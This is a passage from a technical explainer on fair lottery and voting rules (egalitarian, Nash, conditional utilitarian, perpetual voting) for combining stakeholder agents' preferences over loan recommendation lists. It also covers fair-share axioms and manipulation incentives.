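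The rule is fast when there are few outcomes. The number of stages is at most the number of agents times the number of outcomes, and each stage requires solving a few linear programs. The rule is impractical for assignments, because ten agents can be matched to ten users in 3,628,800 ways. The vigilant eating rule of Aziz and Brandl suits those problems better.

With n agents, the rule gives each agent at least a 1/n chance of getting one of its favourite outcomes. However, it ignores how many agents share a view. If nine agents have m as their only favourite and a tenth has l, the rule gives m and l a probability of 1/2 each, while random dictatorship gives m 9/10. Aziz and Stursberg concede that the rule may be too egalitarian for voting.

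### Fair mixing

Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, study the case where each agent simply accepts or rejects each outcome. The probabilities can also be shares of time or money, as when a club schedules meetings for members who are free at different times. An agent's utility is the total probability of the outcomes it accepts. Four rules are especially relevant here:

- The egalitarian rule maximises the lowest utility, then the second lowest, and so on. Aziz and Stursberg's rule reduces to it when agents only accept or reject.
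- The Nash rule maximises the product of the utilities.
- The conditional utilitarian rule gives each agent a 1/n share of the probability, to spend on whichever of its accepted outcomes the most agents accept.
- The utilitarian rule chooses the outcome that the most agents accept.

| Rule | Lottery | Utility of H and A, each | Utility of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each drawn agent imposes its own list | 1/3 each on h, a and l | 1/3 | 1/3 |
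| Conditional utilitarian, or Nash | 2/3 on m, 1/3 on l | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Egalitarian | 1/2 on m, 1/2 on l | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Utilitarian | m for certain | 1 | 0 |

Random priority, in which agents take turns in random order to narrow the outcomes down to those they like best, also gives 2/3 and 1/3 here.

Individual fair share requires each agent to have a utility of at least 1/n, and only the utilitarian rule fails it in this example. Average fair share is stricter. If the agents in a group all accept some outcome, their average utility must be at least the group's share of all agents. H and A both accept m, so their average must be at least 2/3, and L must have at least 1/3. Only the lottery with 2/3 on m and 1/3 on l meets both conditions.

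The egalitarian lottery also fails core fair share, which requires that no group can do better by pooling its members' shares of the decision. H and A together control 2/3 of the probability. If they put all of it on m, each would get 2/3 instead of 1/2.

The choice between these two lotteries depends on what the agents have equal claims to. If they have equal claims to decide, L has no complaint about getting 1/3, since H and A take nothing from L by agreeing on m. If they have equal claims to a satisfactory list, as Broome's theory would imply when the list is the good at stake, the egalitarian lottery is fairer. The second view seems more natural for an operator that sets agents up to protect borrowers, but it puts H and A at a disadvantage for being easy to satisfy together.

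The egalitarian rule partly protects against a party registering a second agent. Adding an exact copy of L changes nothing under this rule, while under the Nash rule it raises L's chance from 1/3 to 1/2. But if L's party accepts two lists that nobody else accepts, it can easily evade this protection by registering one agent for each, which raises its chance from 1/2 to 2/3.

### Incentives to hide agreement

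Shared outcomes also give agents a reason to hide what they accept. Suppose A accepts only m, while H still accepts h and m and L accepts l. The egalitarian lottery again puts 1/2 on m and 1/2 on l, so each agent is satisfied half the time. If H claims to accept only h, the lottery puts 1/3 on each of h, m and l. H is then satisfied 2/3 of the time, because the lottery still includes m for A, while A and L are each satisfied only 1/3 of the time.

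*Fair mixing* shows that the egalitarian rule is immune to such lies if the organiser can exclude agents from outcomes they claimed to reject. A club can do this by turning away members who said they couldn't attend a meeting, but an operator can't do it with a list, because a health loan on the list benefits clinics whatever H reported.

Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2003), in *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences*, found that no rule can be both efficient and strategy-proof while guaranteeing each of n agents a utility of at least 1/n. The conflict remains even if each agent is guaranteed only some positive chance of an outcome it accepts. Brandt, in *Distribution Rules under Dichotomous Preferences*, states this theorem for at least four outcomes and six agents.

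The conditional utilitarian rule gives up some efficiency to be strategy-proof. It is always efficient with up to four agents, but can be slightly inefficient with five. Suppose d satisfies agents 1, 2 and 5, a satisfies 3 and 4, b satisfies 3 and 5, and c satisfies 1 and 4. The rule gives d 3/5, a 1/5, and b and c 1/10 each. Splitting the probability of b and c equally between a and d would raise agent 2's utility from 0.6 to 0.7 and leave everyone else's unchanged. *Fair mixing* proves a limit on this inefficiency. With ten agents, no lottery can raise everyone's utility by more than about 18%.

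The Nash rule is efficient and meets average and core fair share, but agents can manipulate it. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) prove in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* that a false report can at most double an agent's utility under this rule. No rule that meets average fair share has a lower limit. Under the egalitarian rule, the largest possible gain grows in proportion to the number of outcomes. In their experiments with the Nash rule, at least one agent could gain by misreporting in almost every set of reports, but the gains were never large.

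### Repeated shared decisions

An operator makes thousands of lists, so it can also balance the agents' utilities over time without a lottery. *Fair Social Choice in Dynamic Settings*, by Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer, studies a fixed group of agents that share the result of one decision per round. The aim is to maximise the product of the agents' total utilities over all rounds. Maximising the product separately in each round can do worse. For example, if the options in every round are worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) to two agents, the third option has the highest product each time, but alternating between the other two gives each agent an average of 1.5 per round instead of 1.

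The greedy rule picks the option that maximises the product of the agents' totals so far, including the current round. While some totals are still zero, it gives as many agents as possible a positive total. If users with the options h, a, m and l keep arriving, the rule chooses m, then l, and then repeats m, m, l. The shares of rounds going to m and l approach the Nash lottery's 2/3 and 1/3, but L never waits more than two rounds. With a lottery that gives L a 1/3 chance each round, L would have a 1.7% chance of losing ten draws in a row.

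A simpler version weights each agent by 1 divided by its total utility so far and picks the option with the highest weighted sum of utilities. If an agent's utility for a list is the sum of its scores for the loans, the rule can score each loan once and take the top ones. Unlike SCRUF-D's lottery, neither rule depends on the scale of an agent's scores, so multiplying them all by ten changes nothing. That independence is useful when agents stand for goals rather than people. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a department that treats research, teaching and service as three agents when hiring staff.

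Neither rule accounts for future changes in valuations. In simulations with 20 agents, both reached at least 80% of the best possible product when valuations followed a steady or alternating pattern, but fell below 30% when valuations changed abruptly halfway through. Both took less than 0.2 seconds to process 120 rounds of real data on computer applications competing for extra power.

Perpetual voting, which Lackner introduced in 2020, addresses the same problem with votes that only accept or reject. *Perpetual Voting* (2021) lists his three basic requirements: no voter should go too long without a satisfactory decision, unanimous decisions should not affect other decisions, and groups that always vote the same way should win in proportion to their size. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) describes a family of rules that give each voter a weight based on how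 often it has lost, then pick the option whose supporters have the most total weight.

If each agent's weight is 1 plus its number of losses, and l wins ties, the example again gives m, l, m, m, l. The two rules can give different results when some decisions are unanimous. Suppose a single list satisfies H, A and L for each of the first 100 users, and after that they disagree as before. The greedy Nash rule starts from totals of 100 each and chooses m for the next 101 users, because l becomes the better choice only when L's total is about half of each of the others'. Under the loss-based rule, the first 100 users have no effect, since nobody lost, and L waits only one round. The loss-based rule seems better for an agent that needs regular attention.

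But this choice of weights isn't proportional in general. If one group has two voters and two other groups have one each, the large group wins about 60% of the time instead of 50%.

Aird and colleagues distinguish their problem from that of Freeman and colleagues because recommendations are personal, while a vote has one result for everybody. The lists are personal to the lenders, but the stakeholder agents share each list. The options can also change from round to round, so each lender can have a different set of candidate lists.

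Freeman and colleagues warn of free riding, in which an agent understates how much it likes the chosen option, and so looks neglected and gains priority later. They do not expect any rule to be both fair and strategy-proof in the general case. An operator avoids the problem by computing satisfaction from the lists themselves.

### One agent or all of them

Selecting one agent per user is easier to run and explain than combining several agents' votes, because each list is reordered only once and the log records which interest changed it. If a clinic asks why its loan dropped off a list, staff can name the agent responsible and review its settings. If ten agents vote with different weights, there may be no single agent responsible. Neither approach was consistently better on accuracy and fairness in the experiments of Aird and colleagues.

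Selecting one agent misses lists like m, and letting all agents vote doesn't guarantee such a list either. In the Kiva example, splitting the influence evenly among H, A and L leaves A with nothing, although one list would satisfy all three.

The conditional utilitarian rule keeps a single agent responsible. The operator draws one agent and, from the lists that satisfy that agent, picks the one that satisfies the most others. When A wins the first lender, the two African loans tie for third place, and the rule always picks the health loan, so H, A and L are all satisfied. The extra work is small if the operator builds one candidate list for each combination of agents, which means 7 lists for three agents and 1,023 for ten.

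The operator can also keep the probabilistic serial mechanism for the draw and correct for the simplest overlaps beforehand. If the recommender's list for a user already satisfies an agent, the agent can leave that user off its ranking, as L could with the first lender. It then uses its eating time on users for whom it needs the decision right. This doesn't cover effects that depend on which other agent wins, such as H's preference for A over L. Where those effects are common, the operator needs a rule that ranks whole lists.
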